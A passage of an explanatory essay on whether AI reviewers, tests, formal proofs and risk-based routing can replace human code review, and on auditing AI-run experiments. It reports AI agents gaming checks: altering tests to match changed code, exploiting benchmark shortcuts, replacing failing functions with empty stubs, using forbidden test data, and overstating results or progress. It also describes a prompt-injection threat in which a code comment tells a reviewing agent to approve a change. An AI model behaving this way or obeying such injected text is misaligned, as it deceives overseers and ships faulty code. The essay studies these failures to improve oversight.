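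Osmani reports the 49% figure for CodeRabbit's tool in the Martian benchmark of early 2026, which he describes as independent. CodeRabbit had the best recall and the best combined score in that benchmark. In another benchmark, its competitor Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. The ranking depends on which code and faults the testers choose.

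According to Osmani, Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from the company's own review tool as incorrect. That figure isn't comparable with the 49%, because it excludes any wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

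Those bugs had got past all the checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them is better than it sounds. But the other two thirds would still have reached users. The figure also measures only detection, which prevents an incident only if somebody acts on the finding. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code, so the test provides little evidence about how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote.

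### The argument for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change. Agents would approve most bug fixes, small features and updates. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code that the law requires a named person to be responsible for.

His case rests partly on the weakness of human review. He argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, and because studying it properly takes too much effort. The company then has the delay of human review without much of the protection. This has some support in the overconfidence that Dissanayake and colleagues measured and in the growth in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company.

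Monperrus also argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. An agent can keep the full file, its history and the tests in view at once, and it doesn't tire. It could pass on knowledge by writing an explanation of each change as it merges. AI tools already review most pull requests at that company, so coverage, at least, is easy to achieve.

This part of the case is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of his evidence is about agents writing fixes, which is a different task from finding faults in someone else's. The main studies of automated review he cites are from 2022 and 2023. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but the same model can comment differently on the same change when run twice. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and recommends replacing them with pair programming and mentoring, which would use some of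 the hours saved.

Monperrus raises several objections himself. One is that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change. He says nobody has fully solved this problem, and human reviewers don't have it. It is a strong reason not to let an agent approve strangers' changes on its own, and public projects receive such changes all the time.

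In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Having people read every line would limit output to what reviewers can read, so he instead recommends combining different kinds of evidence, such as tests written by people, programs that search code for known faults using fixed rules, and a trial release to a few users. A failure in the trial release is evidence of a fault even if every model approved the code.

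### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a person misses 40 of every 100 faults and a model misses 50. The number of faults that get past both depends on how many of those 40 the model also misses.

| Of the faults the person misses, the model also misses | Faults that get past both, per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 50% (unrelated misses) | 20 |
| 67% | 27 |
| All | 40 |

If the company drops the human reviewer, 50 faults get through. The person would have stopped 30 of those if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but only 10 if the model misses everything the person misses.

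Monperrus proposes replacing the human reviewer with several agents that must all agree before a change merges. Two models that each miss 50 of 100 faults would let 25 through if their misses were unrelated, close to the 20 that a person and a model would let through. If both models miss the same faults, all 50 get through. The case for ending human review as a way of finding defects therefore depends heavily on how often models miss the same faults.

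Requiring both models to approve a change also increases false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 20% of sound changes and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will block 36% of them, and someone then has to sort out the blocked changes.

Anthropic's retrospective test hints at whether people and models miss the same bugs. Assuming people had reviewed the code behind those incidents, Claude missed about 67% of the serious bugs that they had missed (third row of the table). This doesn't show that their misses overlap more than chance would predict. Showing that would also require Claude's miss rate on ordinary bugs, and bugs that cause incidents may be harder for any reviewer to catch.

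### Do models miss the same faults?

The evidence on shared errors between models is thin. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code; 93.4% of those places were flagged by just one tool, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that a team should run two tools of different design.

The experiment shows that different tools make different comments, but some of those comments were probably false alarms. Tools could differ in their false alarms and still miss the same real faults. The engineer also had no list of the faults that all four missed. Osmani himself expects models to have "broadly correlated blind spots", especially when they come from the same family.

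c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, comes closer to measuring what every tool misses. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that today's review agents collectively handle only about 40% of its real-world review tasks. If this means that at least one agent succeeded on each of those tasks, then every agent failed on the other 60% or so, and running more of the same agents would not help with most of the tasks. The agents may fail together because they share blind spots, or because the tasks need knowledge that none of them had.

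Agents from different companies now often review each other's code. *AI Reviews AI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of this practice by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, who drew on 2.8 million agent-written pull requests. Such logs can show whether one company's tool comments more on another company's code than on its own. But to measure how often reviewers miss the same faults, researchers need code changes with known faults, so that they can record which reviewers caught each one. They could plant faults, as Tufano and colleagues did for human reviewers, and include faults that models introduced by themselves.

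Until someone does this on a large scale, a company can't know whether its second model catches an extra 25 of every 100 faults or no extra ones. But it has some reason to prefer a check that works differently from a model, such as a test.

### What a test can and cannot show

A test runs the code, so it can reveal faults that are hard to see on the page. Its result also doesn't depend on how tired its author is or how tidy the code looks. But, like the three-row export test, it covers only what somebody thought to specify.

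If a model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the requirements may affect both. Suppose an export should keep empty rows, but the model writes code that drops them. It may also write a test that expects them to be missing. The reviewer would then see a passing test even though the code is wrong.

The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to their value. Bhati cites a study by another Chen and colleagues of tests that coding agents wrote while working on benchmark tasks. The agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests only displayed a value without checking that it was right. In Meta's Instagram trial of a test-writing tool, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests did not. The tool filters out the rest before an engineer sees them.

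Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. Bhati reports that in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, agents exploited a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts. Osmani warns that an agent may change a program's behavior and then alter the test to match. He advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

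Sumner's translation of Bun shows how much a good set of tests can do. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig code, excluding comments. Sumner wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory faults. In May 2026, up to 64 instances of Claude at a time wrote the Rust version in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed about a year.

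The change added about a million lines. At ten lines a minute, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours to read them, or about ten months of full-time work. Sumner read many of them next to the original Zig code, but he spent more of his effort checking whether the reviewing instances were catching differences between the two versions. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

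He merged the change once it passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. On one Linux system, the test suite had about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

These tests were unusually strong evidence for two reasons. They already existed for the old version, so the model didn't choose what they checked. They were also in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, so the same tests could run on both. The compiler was a weaker check. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, and he had to add a rule against such workarounds.

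The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a debugging check contained an instruction that the program needed. Zig ran the instruction in every version of the program, but Rust removed the whole check from the version that users receive. Two instances of Claude had reviewed every line, so the model that wrote the code and its reviewers may have shared a blind spot.

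Another regression cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded. A test could have caught the regression only if it used more than about 270,000 long file names.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19, but more may emerge. When he published his account on 8 July 2026, the Rust version was available only as a preview, but it already had many users through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, but others can inspect Bun's code and report its faults.

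Passing the tests also shows only that the new version matches the old one in the behavior the tests cover. The Rust release fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, even though the team had run its tests on every commit. One of these bugs leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time Bun packaged a project.

After the merge, the team began fuzzing parts of the program, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people review. Fuzzing can try inputs that nobody thought of, but it mostly detects crashes and similar failures, so it would not detect a file that exports without an error but has the wrong contents.

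Few changes have an older version to copy. Someone has to decide how a new feature should behave before anyone can test for that behaviour.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. A model is counted as having solved a problem if its code passes the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed.

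The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the standard, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

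They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. These functional failures are stronger evidence against relying on tests than the style problems are. Style may matter less if agents do most of the later maintenance.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human author, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The 68% also suggests that human review is inconsistent, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

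Tests can also reject valid solutions, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this may happen when a test was written for one particular change. To check for this, METR had maintainers read 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. But when OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that a leading model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, according to Bhati. OpenAI chose tasks where flaws were likely, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

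### Proofs that a machine can check

A test checks particular cases, whereas a proof can cover all of them. A formal proof is an argument written in a language, such as Lean, that is exact enough for a program to check every step. The model that writes the proof can be large and unreliable, because a small trusted program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results.

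A reader then doesn't need to follow the proof, but does need to read the statement it proves. Suppose a model proves that every row in an exported file also appears in the customer's table. An empty file satisfies that statement, so it should also require every row of the table to appear in the file. Even then, it doesn't cover accents or the order of the columns.

The reader should also check that the proof is complete and doesn't assume what it is meant to show. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry". In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in mathematics and computer science, and Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no such steps.

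### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had such a proof and 216 did not.

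A mathematician has to read the argument for any result that has no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if someone had written that step in Lean.

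The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worries about errors in the majority that have not been formalised. Reading them will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, so that mathematicians could spend their time on what the results mean.

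Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. A machine-checked proof is valid however often the model failed on other problems. The other attempts matter more for the unchecked results, because selecting the arguments that look successful from thousands may also select some whose errors are hard to see.

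Even a machine-checked proof may not support the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper would still be studying an argument that the machine did not check.

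People may also learn nothing from a proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript, even though it was about one of his favourite problems. Other mathematicians will struggle to build on a result they can't understand, much as engineers struggle to maintain code that nobody on their team understands.

Proofs are harder to use for ordinary software. Mathematicians can often state a result in a few lines, even if its proof fills hundreds of pages. A complete specification of an export button would have to cover accented characters, empty rows, very large tables and every program that reads the file, and it could be as long as the code. People also don't read such specifications reliably. Kaufman and Murali found this even with one-line assertions.

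## Which code changes should a person still read?

AI reviewers, tests and proofs all leave some faults for people to find, but few teams that rely heavily on coding agents have time to read every change. If a team doesn't decide in advance which changes to leave unread, overloaded reviewers will make that choice themselves, approving some changes after barely looking at them.

### Weighing the cost of reading against the expected loss

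One rule is to read a change when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change still contains a serious fault after the automated checks, and d is the chance that the reader finds it. L is the loss the fault would cause, and c is the cost of reading. The left side is the average loss that reading prevents.

The two cases below use invented figures. In both, d is 0.5, about what developers achieved in the easier experiments with planted faults, and c is $100, or 40 minutes at $150 an hour.

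| Change | p | L | Average loss prevented | Worth reading at $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 0.5% | $2,000 | $5 | No |
| Change to payment code | 3% | $200,000 | $3,000 | Yes |

Both answers hold even if the estimate of p is far off. The routine update is worth reading only if p is above 10%, which is twenty times the assumed figure. The payment change is worth reading unless p is below 0.1%.

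If reviewers are short of time, c should also include the value of reviewing other changes instead. For example, a reviewer who takes forty minutes to read a routine update may have time only to glance at a payment change.

### Where the rule breaks down

Most teams don't know p. They may have merged only a few dozen changes of a particular kind, and their records show only the faults that somebody noticed. L is uncertain too, and a firm that ignores its customers' losses will set it too low.

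Extreme losses are harder to handle. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 million justifies $500 of reading at the same d, but no team has enough data to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million. If the loss would bankrupt the company, good years can't make up for it. Requiring review for all code of certain kinds, such as code that handles passwords, is safer than estimating p for each change.

The rule also treats changes one at a time, although faults can interact. One change might make an export button load a whole table into memory, and another might raise the maximum table size. Each looks harmless alone, but together they could crash the server. An agent may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of changes, so that many small losses occur at once.

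Finally, unread code adds to a team's cognitive debt and makes later reviews harder. If skipping a 40-minute review adds five minutes to each of the next 20 reviews of the same file, the team loses 100 minutes to save 40. The rule doesn't count this extra time or what colleagues learn from reading, so it undervalues review of code that people will often have to change.

### Auditing changes that nobody read

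Random audits give a team a better estimate of p. Someone closely studies a random sample of the changes that nobody read. If 1% of such changes contained a serious fault, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, if the audit finds no serious faults, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audited changes.

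This assumes that auditors find every serious fault. If they find only half, the 300 clean audits put the rate below about 2%, still far under the 10% at which the routine update becomes worth reading. About 60 clean audits would have been enough to show that the rate is below 10%. The team would need about 6,000 to justify leaving payment changes unread, so in practice it should keep reading those changes.

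Vercel, a web hosting company, has published a similar calculation based on reverts. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that 671 low-risk changes skipped human review and that the company reverted none of them. They put the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%. This is weaker evidence than 671 clean audits would be, because reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed.

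Audit results also go out of date when the team switches to another model or the agents start doing a different kind of work.

### Routing changes by risk

Meta has built the rule's basic idea into a system called RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from programs that apply a fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Engineers approve the transformation once, and its changes then merge without individual review. Changes from an AI agent following a standard set of instructions can be approved automatically only if changes made with those instructions caused no production incidents and few reverts over the previous 60 days. Meta also caps how many of these changes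 can merge each day, at between 10 and 2,000, to limit the damage from a repeated mistake.

Each of the agent's changes must then pass three checks, and a person reviews any change that fails one. Fixed rules exclude some code, including open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law. A statistical model compares the change's risk with that of other changes. A language model reads the change and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher.

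Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score where flagging 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain 30 of them and the other 9,000 contain 20. With d at 0.5 and c at $100, reading a flagged change pays if an incident costs more than about $6,700, while reading an unflagged one pays only if an incident costs more than $90,000. A team that reads only the flagged changes still leaves 40% of the changes that would cause incidents unread.

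Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues caution that Meta did not assign changes at random. RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents even if people had read them all. To measure what human review adds, Meta could send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

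Vercel uses a language model to label code changes as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a human reviewer. The company reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway, and none of the 671 that nobody reviewed. If both groups had the same underlying revert rate as the reviewed changes, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among the 671, so the data show no clear difference. Engineers may also have requested review for the changes they were less sure about.

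The label is a weak point in this approach. Vercel's model marks 92% of security changes as high risk, so it marks about 1 in 12 as low risk. To reduce this danger, the company always requires human review for certain protected files and for changes to 100 or more files.

Routing should also leave reviewers more time for risky changes. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the risk labels may have prompted some of these concerns, and the share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with little scrutiny stayed almost the same. During the trial, only one rollback involved an incident, and it reversed a change that the model had marked as high risk and a person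 had approved.

At Customer.io, a marketing software company, AI-approved changes took a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before AI approval was introduced. According to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, changes the system sent to people took about a day. These were presumably harder than average, so the longer time doesn't show that sending them to people slowed them down.

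### Making changes cheaper to check and easier to undo

A team can also reduce c or L, or raise d. Size limits help with c and d, because reviewers find more faults in short changes. The reviewing agent described in Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* refuses to approve large changes and tells authors to break them up. But an agent can split one risky change into ten that look harmless, so reviewers still need to see how the parts fit together.

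Authors can save the reviewer time by supplying evidence of testing, such as the output of a test that exports accented names. But in a survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of developers said that changes lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time.

The same survey asked developers which practices they had used or seen, and which two helped most. Only 18% had used or seen size limits, compared with 41% for authors reviewing their own changes first and 36% for authors explaining their intent. For each practice, roughly 60% to 70% of the developers who had used or seen it put it in their top two. Size limits may therefore be about as helpful as the more common practices, though the survey recorded opinions and did not measure effects.

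Senior approval has less evidence behind it and uses the scarcest reviewers. Danjou (2026), whose company Mergify sells tools for merging changes, observes in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain parts of the code. Ona, a software company, asks for senior approval of the review rules instead, so one decision can cover thousands of changes. According to Benjamin Stark, the head of product design and engineering must consent to any change to the criteria for automatic approval or the reviewing agent's instructions, and to any replacement of the AI model.

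Staged release reduces the loss L. If the payment change goes to 1% of customers first and the team catches the fault there, the loss might be $2,000 instead of $200,000. Reading the change would then prevent an average loss of only $30, so the rule would no longer require a person to read it.

Relying on rollback works only if somebody notices the fault quickly and the team can undo the harm. Rolling back restores the old code, but it doesn't recover leaked passwords. A missing accent mark might also go unnoticed until every customer has the new version. Danjou recommends saving close review for changes that are hard to roll back, alter behaviour or affect shared parts of the code.

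Intercom, which makes customer-service software, relies heavily on quick rollback. Its code reaches users an average of 12 minutes after merging, and the company expects the engineer responsible to watch it and be ready to reverse it. The company says downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its releases doubled. It changed many other practices in that period, so rollback may not account for all of the improvement.

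### Open-source projects that limit submissions

A company can merge a low-risk change unread because it knows who submitted it, but an open-source project can't safely do this with a stranger's change, which might hide an attack. The project's maintainers, the people who decide what enters the code, must either read the change or reject it.

In his February 2026 essay *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that projects should turn away more submissions. When submissions arrive faster than people can review them, he writes, a project can keep working only by slowing the inflow or discarding some of it. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests at the time. Many changes in such a queue fall so far behind the current code that nobody can merge them. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted.

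Maintainers have to judge whether a submission is likely to be worth the time it takes to read. If one submission in ten is good enough to merge and saves the project $500 of work, maintainers who spend $100 reviewing each submission spend $1,000 for every $500 they save. AI makes this worse by adding poor submissions and by making the good ones easier to replace.

Steve Ruiz's drawing-software company, tldraw, decided to close all outside pull requests automatically. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) describes submissions that looked good and passed their tests but came from people who didn't know the project. In some cases, Ruiz had used an AI tool to turn his rough notes into bug reports, the tool had invented problems, and outsiders' agents had written fixes for them. He concluded that if writing code is easy, he can do it himself, since he understands what the project needs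 better than outside contributors do.

The Ladybird web browser stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026. Kling (2026) explains in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a substantial patch used to be reasonable evidence of effort and good faith, but AI has made such patches easy to produce. A browser is also an attractive target, since one disguised vulnerability could expose its users. Ladybird was preparing its first release and wanted tighter control of its code anyway. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that Ladybird's policy does not establish AI as the only cause of the change.

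Other projects set conditions instead. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, in August 2025 the terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. By late January 2026 it allowed AI-generated changes only from maintainers or for problems the maintainers had already agreed to fix. That same month, according to codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, OpenAI's Codex project stopped taking unsolicited pull requests, even though Codex is itself a coding agent.

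These cases are not typical. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Of the 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions, the most common were closing pull requests aggressively (48.4%) and banning users (20.8%).

Banning contributors who submit poor AI-generated code may achieve little, because many seem to do it only once. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for submissions that maintainers had labelled as "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786 from 1,074 contributors, and the median contributor had submitted only one. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and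 two of those accounted for 42%. The count misses poor submissions that were closed without a label, and some of the rise may come from more maintainers using the label.

### The cost to newcomers

Limits on submissions most affect people with no record in a project. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges this effect of GitHub's own controls, which let maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators or turn them off entirely. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which one-time contributors became less likely, relative to other contributors, to have their changes merged. That could be due to stricter maintainers, worse submissions or both.

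The projects may lose too, because many of them find new maintainers through first submissions. Kling says many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending patches to projects they cared about. *You can contribute if you* (2026) reports that Zig, a programming language project, regards reviewing a newcomer's first change as an investment in a possible future contributor. The code itself may not be worth the reviewer's time. If an agent wrote it and the submitter learned nothing, the project has spent reviewer time without gaining a contributor. Zig bans AI-written contributions from everyone.

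Some projects try to stay open to new contributors. Six projects in the same study, including Firefox, reserve easy tasks for newcomers. Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, has built a system called Vouch, in which trusted maintainers vouch for new contributors. But a newcomer who knows nobody in the project still needs a way to earn that trust. Ladybird continues to welcome bug reports and design discussion, which can show care and understanding but give maintainers less evidence that someone can write good code.

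### Who answers for code that nobody read?

Most organisations that allow unread changes still hold a person responsible. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change is responsible for the outcome even if AI wrote and approved the change. Of the policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 43.4% explicitly make the human contributor accountable. Sometimes there is no second reviewer to share that responsibility. On public GitHub projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written pull requests examined only by their author.

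Making someone responsible for a change doesn't ensure that they can do anything about a fault in it. An engineer who ships thirty unread changes a day can't explain them all, and blaming them for an outage won't prevent the next one. Holding the engineer responsible is more reasonable if they can delay a change, ask for a human review and roll it back. Meta lets people use automatic approval for their own changes only if they belong to an on-call rota, so that somebody is available when the code fails.

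Whoever decides that a class of changes can go unread should answer for that decision. If a faulty payment change merges because a manager loosened the risk threshold, the manager had more control over the outcome than the engineer who followed the rule. Ona's requirement for senior consent makes it clear who made the decision.

Ronacher doubts that responsibility can move to machines, and compares software with the textile industry. Once factories took over, the factory, not the individual weaver, was responsible for bad cloth and replaced it. A software company could likewise take responsibility as a whole and compensate its customers, but compensation is a poor remedy when a fault has exposed their medical records.

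### When approval speed becomes a target

The easiest way to meet a target for approval speed is to read less. Suppose the reviewer of the payment change only glances at it, and the chance of finding the fault drops from 50% to 5%. The average loss prevented then falls from $3,000 to $300, but the log still shows a human approval, with a shorter review time.

Newman and colleagues asked developers to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, and 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often, while 13% said they felt it less often. One interviewee said people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Making review mandatory does little to prevent such rushed approvals. Phamous and colleagues found that before Vercel introduced automatic approval, people had approved over half of the changes without comment and 18% in under five minutes.

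A target for automatic approvals can cause a similar problem, because a team that falls short can reach it by loosening the criteria. Intercom discusses a goal of having AI approve more than half of its pull requests, though it argues that this relieves engineers of the pressure to approve changes carelessly.

A company could guard against both problems by auditing a random sample of all merged changes, including those that people approved. If auditors find more serious faults as approvals get faster, reviewers are saving time by checking the code less carefully.

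## Why are machine-run experiments hard to check?

A faulty experiment usually still produces a plausible number, and other researchers may build on it for months before anyone finds the mistake. To find it sooner, a reviewer may have to study the code and the history of the experiment as well as the paper.

### Six ways a finished experiment can mislead

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a small model's score on a test from 80% to 84%. The scoring code might count unanswered questions as correct. Some test questions and their answers might have leaked into the training data. The metric might be easy to game. For example, if the scorer accepts any reply that contains the right word, a model can score well by listing every possible answer.

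The comparison might also be unfair. The agent may have spent days tuning the new method but run the old one (the baseline) with default settings. It may have tried forty versions of the new method and reported only the best. Finally, a real gain on this test might be reported as evidence that the method improves models in general.

A reviewer may have up to three records: the paper, the code and the run log, which lists every command the agent ran and every result it received. The table gives a rough idea of whether a careful reviewer could find each fault in each record.

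| Fault | Paper | Code | Full run log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Rarely | Yes, by close reading or a rerun | Sometimes, from odd intermediate results |
| Test data in the training data | Rarely | Often | Yes, if it shows where the data came from |
| Gamed metric | Sometimes | Often | Yes, if it includes the model's answers |
| Weak baseline | Often, if it gives the settings | Yes | Yes, including the time spent tuning each method |
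| Selective reporting | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Conclusion wider than the data | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, from cases that failed |

The final code can look clean even when the result is contaminated, because the agent may have obtained the test data at an earlier stage. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent in their own research system used a file of saved predictions while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. An AI auditor with access to the log traced the file to a download of the test data, which the researchers had told the agent to avoid. The researchers then restored the project to an earlier state, tightened the agent's internet access and reran the later work.

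A metric can also mislead even when nobody games it. Suppose a method gains 5 points on common questions, which make up 90% of the test, but loses 20 points on rare ones. Its average rises by 2.5 points, but it may be worse where users most need it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls this an inversion, because the overall score ranks the worse candidate higher. A reviewer can spot it only if the paper or the log breaks the score down by question type.

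### How much reviewers find in each record

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how well an AI auditor finds such faults. They took projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan, run and write up machine-learning experiments. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault. Where a fault was rare, they planted it. For instance, they created a data leak by changing the code to include the test data in the training data, then altered the log to match.

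The auditor judged each project from the paper alone, and then from the paper, log and code together. The table shows how often the auditor reported a fault in projects that had one and, in brackets, in projects that did not.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% (52%) | 87% (42%) |
| Test data in the training data | 47% (56%) | 83% (22%) |
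| Misused metric | 42% (44%) | 76% (29%) |
| Selective reporting | 32% (25%) | 67% (27%) |

The auditor, a 2025 AI model, was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the log and the code. Luo and colleagues did not test the log and the code separately, so it is unclear which helped more. Newer models may do better.

Even with the full record, false alarms would outnumber real faults in many settings. If 10 of 100 projects had leaked test data, this auditor would flag about 8 of them and 20 sound projects.

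Luo and colleagues also found a fault they had not planted. In one experiment they secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in 4 of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and some of its papers didn't mention this, so their readers would have seen only an excellent score.

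People also find little without the log. Queen and colleagues planted errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight reviewers an hour each. Four had the paper and the code and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four could also question an AI auditor with access to the full log, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing their own system. The second group also had more information and more help, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

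A badly organised log is much less useful. In another test by Queen and colleagues, AI auditors examined a report from an ordinary coding agent. The researchers had removed a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments in the log.

An experiment's records can all agree and still be wrong. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces every number in a report back to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Dong was testing his own tool, but any check that only compares records will miss an error that appears in all of them.

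Agents' accounts of their own progress also need checking. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with their logs in 119 runs, on tasks such as chip design and speeding up model training. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. The researchers used an AI model to extract the claims, so the exact figures depend partly on how well it read the logs.

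### Two papers rejected by the people who knew the question best

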